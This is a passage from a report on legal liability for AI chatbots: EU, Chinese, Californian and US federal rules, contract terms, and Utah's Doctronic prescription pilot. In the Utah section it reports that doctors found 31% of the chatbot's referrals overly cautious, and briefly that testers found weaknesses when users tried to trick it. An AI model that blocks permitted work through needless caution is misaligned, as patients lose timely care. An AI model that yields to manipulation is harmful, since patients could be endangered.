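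Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) make the exemption fairly hard to claim. William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* reports that the reviewer must examine the substance and check facts, and that the public must be able to identify who holds editorial responsibility. A publisher also loses the exemption if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. Apple's rewritten BBC headlines show why that condition is useful.

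Few other rules connect reviewing a text with being responsible for it. But a publisher can add a label instead of employing a reviewer, and a label costs almost nothing and doesn't make the text more accurate. A chatbot's private answer to one person is also hard to describe as published. The Act's basic requirement for chatbots is that users know they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), and the parent asking about insulin already knows that.

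### Europe's new rules on defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if nobody was careless. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product, including AI systems that people use online or get for free. National governments had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

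Older products remain under the rules from 1985. For chatbots, it can be unclear which rules apply because companies keep changing them. The law treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the company makes the change through a software update. A chatbot that gets a new model in 2027 would probably come under the new rules, but a small correction might not be enough.

Suppose a German pharmacy's chatbot gives the bad insulin advice in 2027. The pharmacy would count as a manufacturer if it had commissioned the chatbot or presented it under its own name. The developer could also be liable as the maker of a defective component, but it could try to show that the pharmacy's instructions caused the defect. If both were liable, the family could claim the full amount from either. If the developer was based outside the EU, the family could also pursue its importer or authorised representative.

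On the directive's wording, neither company could reduce the child's compensation by blaming the parent. A court can reduce it if the injured person, or someone they are responsible for, was at fault. A child isn't responsible for a parent, so the parent counts as a third party. National law might still let either company ask the parent to contribute.

A notice that the chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't be enough to protect the companies either. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as misuse caused by a user's lapse of concentration.

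It is less clear whether a wrong answer can be a defect. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's highest court considered a case in which an Austrian newspaper columnist mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot's advice about insulin.

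That argument probably won't always work, because a chatbot's software produces the advice as it runs, whereas a newspaper only prints what a columnist wrote. The preamble says that software can cause damage "through its execution" and that manufacturers remain liable if they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. A family could also argue that the defect was the software's failure to ask about the last injection. Still, the companies' argument remains credible until the court rules on it.

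The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, or invasions of privacy and discrimination by themselves. The injured child could therefore claim under it, but a customer like Moffatt who paid too much for a flight could not. The two German publishers couldn't either, because only individuals can claim.

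#### What the family would have to prove

The family would have to prove that the product was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. That is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. Once the family has presented a plausible case, the court must be able to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

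When technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can also let the family show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, without explaining how the model works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions. A European with a physical injury would not need the evidence of carelessness that Walters lacked.

In most member states, a company can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. This defence should rarely help with wrong answers of a known kind. Healey and colleagues, for example, found the missing insulin warnings by asking 120 questions.

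#### The open-source exemption

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a pharmacy builds a model exempted this way into its chatbot, the pharmacy can be liable but the model's developer can't. If a parent runs the same model on a laptop, the family may have nobody to claim against.

This is a sensible way to protect volunteers, who could not afford to insure software they give away. It is less obvious that a large company should get the same protection when it publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its other services. Such a company would have to show that it wasn't acting commercially, and that its licence lets people freely use, change and redistribute the software. Charging for the software makes the supply commercial. So does collecting personal data in return, unless the developer uses the data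 only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

### Making the provider answer in China and California

China's interim measures make a company that offers generative AI to the public responsible as the producer of the content. This avoids the American argument under Section 230 over who produced the output. When a provider finds illegal content, it must stop generating and distributing it, correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

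The April 2023 draft of China's generative AI measures would have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, which a company can do. The Hangzhou court still considered whether the company was at fault, so being the producer of the content doesn't make a provider liable for every error. The measures also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so they serve the government's control of speech as well as user safety.

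California's AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defense that the AI caused it autonomously. This rules out the argument that the Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. But AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that others share the fault. OpenAI's main arguments against the Raines are of this kind, so AB 316 would not have barred them.

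SB 243 sets more specific duties, but only for companion chatbots, meaning those that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. If users could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person, the operator must tell them it is an AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and are not talking to a human.

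People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which would give outsiders some of the figures they now lack. Compliance with the reminder rule is easy to check, but a chatbot can send a reminder every three hours and still give terrible advice in between. The law exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, so it would not cover the pharmacy's chatbot.

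### Pre-emption and a federal duty of care

Congress could override, or pre-empt, state laws like these. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also called for a federal law to replace many of them, but not those on child safety, so SB 243 may be safer than AB 316. The order can't override state laws by itself, because that takes Congress or a court.

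The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers who failed to take reasonable care in designing them or warning about them. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their product for a client, provided that the developers disclose how it works and where it fails. Either bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by early January 2027.

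A duty of care would put pressure on developers, who can often prevent harm more easily than users can, while still letting them offer useful products that sometimes make mistakes. It would help most with questions that judges now settle case by case, such as whether a chatbot is a product.

Critics object that "reasonable care" is vague, and that a small developer can't afford to find out in court what it means. They also object that companies might stop their AI from answering medical questions, as they might under strict liability. Both objections have some force, but state negligence law already requires companies to take reasonable care and is just as vague. A legislature could make the standard clearer by naming specific precautions, as California did for companion chatbots.

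Lummis's bill makes more sense for a radiologist than for a doctor who approves hundreds of drafts and may be responsible for errors that few people in the same position would catch. It would not protect the developer when a parent uses a chatbot at home, because no professional is involved.

### Banning a use

The EU's agreed text bans nudification apps and also bans companies from marketing AI systems without reasonable measures to prevent people from making nudified images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The same rules apply to child sexual abuse material. The new provisions apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

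The requirement for reasonable measures matters for general products like Grok. xAI could say that it built an image editor, not a nudification app, but it would still have to show that it took reasonable steps to stop users from digitally undressing strangers. Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A ban works well here because the harm is easy to describe and the images have little value. It would work poorly for wrong medical answers, because nobody can write a rule that bans only those. The fines don't go to the women in the pictures, who would have to bring their own claims. A 2026 Utah law, H.B. 276, lets people take action against someone who makes intimate images of them with AI, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

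### Passing the risk on by contract

AI companies' terms warn users about errors, ask them to check the answers and limit what the company will pay. Anthropic's consumer terms, like OpenAI's, leave the checking to the user, who should not rely on an output without independently confirming that it is accurate. The main financial terms at the end of 2025 were:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
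| Most the company would pay a consumer | $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | $100 or the last six months' fees, whichever is greater |
| Most it would pay a business, with some exceptions | The last 12 months' fees | The last 12 months' fees |
| Claims it would cover for a business | Mainly that the service infringes intellectual property | Mainly that the service infringes intellectual property |
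| Claims a business must cover for it | Including those about the customer's own application | Including those about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses |

Under these terms, a parent could recover at most $100 if they used ChatGPT for free, or $240 if they paid $20 a month for a year, and either amount would cover little of a child's hospital bill.

An indemnity is a promise to cover legal claims against someone else, and AI developers offer it only for the risks they are willing to take. If a pharmacy's chatbot copies a novel, the developer may pay for the lawsuit, but it generally makes no such promise if the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. Copyright claims worried business customers enough to affect sales, and a developer can estimate the cost of those claims more easily than the cost of every injury its model might cause.

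Suppose a pharmacy pays a developer $6,000 a year, and a court orders the two to pay an injured child $2 million. Under their contract, the pharmacy might recover no more than $6,000 from the developer. Under terms like OpenAI's, the developer could ask the pharmacy to cover the entire $2 million, because the claim concerns the pharmacy's own application. If the pharmacy went bankrupt, the developer would have to pay the child. These terms divide the loss between the companies, but they don't reduce what the child can claim.

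Contracts generally bind only the people who agree to them. Being the subject of a false summary did not make Walters a party to OpenAI's terms, so their liability cap could not have limited his claim. But OpenAI's warnings to its users helped defeat the claim, so a warning can weaken a third party's case even though the contract can't bar it.

The law also limits the terms companies can impose on their users. The new EU directive doesn't let a manufacturer use a contract to exclude or cap its liability to an injured person. American courts are more willing to enforce such terms, but many refuse when a company has been grossly negligent. Users who read only the terms may think they have fewer rights than they do.

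### An eye test whose maker accepted liability

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. It was the first device of its kind that could give a result without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic take the photographs, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

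In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, the software detected about 87% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared about 91% of those without it. The FDA therefore knew that the software would miss roughly one in eight people with the disease. But many diabetic patients skip their eye exams, which leaves any retinopathy they have undetected.

The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and took out malpractice insurance. Its founder, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued that a family doctor who can't read the images shouldn't answer for the diagnosis. The doctor would still be responsible for using the test on the wrong patients or ignoring its result.

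This is a fair division, and it puts the cost on the party that can improve the software. The company could afford it because the test is limited to one question about one disease and has a measured error rate. The developer of a general chatbot would have to insure answers about insulin, wild mushrooms and everything else people ask about.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a broader use of AI in medicine. A chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*,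 so the chatbot can't renew insulin.

State law normally reserves this work for licensed professionals. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends enforcement of some of those rules for 12 months. It removes the doctor's review in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
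|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Only the first phase has human review in the strict sense. If the chatbot later issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, doctors checking 10% of all renewals would expect to see one of the ten, and the patient might already have taken the medicine. Pharmacists can still refer a renewal to a doctor. The state has since lengthened the first phase, so each group of medicines now needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance. Two drugs have also come off the list.

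#### The results so far

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommendations.

The 97% figure is generous to the chatbot because a second doctor looked only at cases the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. Doctors thought that 31% of the chatbot's clinical referrals were overly cautious. That is a much safer kind of mistake than a wrongful approval, but Doctronic now says it can adjust the system to approve more.

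The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* notes that doctors agreed with Doctronic's chatbot about as often as with one another. However, Utah's standards vary between pilots. Legion Health's similar pilot for renewing psychiatric medicines needs more than 98% agreement to leave its first phase, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's signed agreement lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no figure. If Utah measured agreement the same way in both pilots, Doctronic's 91% would fall below Legion's threshold.

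About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But doctors were still approving every renewal, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how safe the chatbot would be without them. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick it. The state did not yet have robust evidence of the benefits.

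Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the program in March 2026. According to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, their chairman, Alan Smith, pointed out that the drug list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops an ulcer. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That addressed the immediate worry, but not the objection to what comes next. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Doctronic's earlier study compared diagnoses and treatment plans in 500 telehealth consultations and did not test refills.

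In July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every refill, but Doctronic expected to stop needing their reviews soon. The pilot's first term ended in October, and the state had to decide whether to extend it. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, were joining Utah's wider experiment by then, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

#### Who answers for a bad renewal

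Doctronic says its malpractice insurance explicitly covers its AI, according to Medical Economics (2026). The state now requires companies in its medical pilots to carry such insurance or self-insure, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms. Patients and third parties keep their right to sue. Doctronic must also protect the two state agencies that signed the agreement from claims arising from its work.

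The state's FAQ adds that a licensed doctor's name appears on every prescription, so that there is "an accountable practitioner behind every order". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promised not to discipline a doctor solely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that relied on the AI, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to the doctor, who in the last phase may never have seen the request, but it means the named doctor has less responsibility than a patient would expect.

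A patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice, though it may be hard to prove that the doctor was careless with a case they never saw. The company and its insurer are more obvious targets. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether a company like Doctronic is responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.
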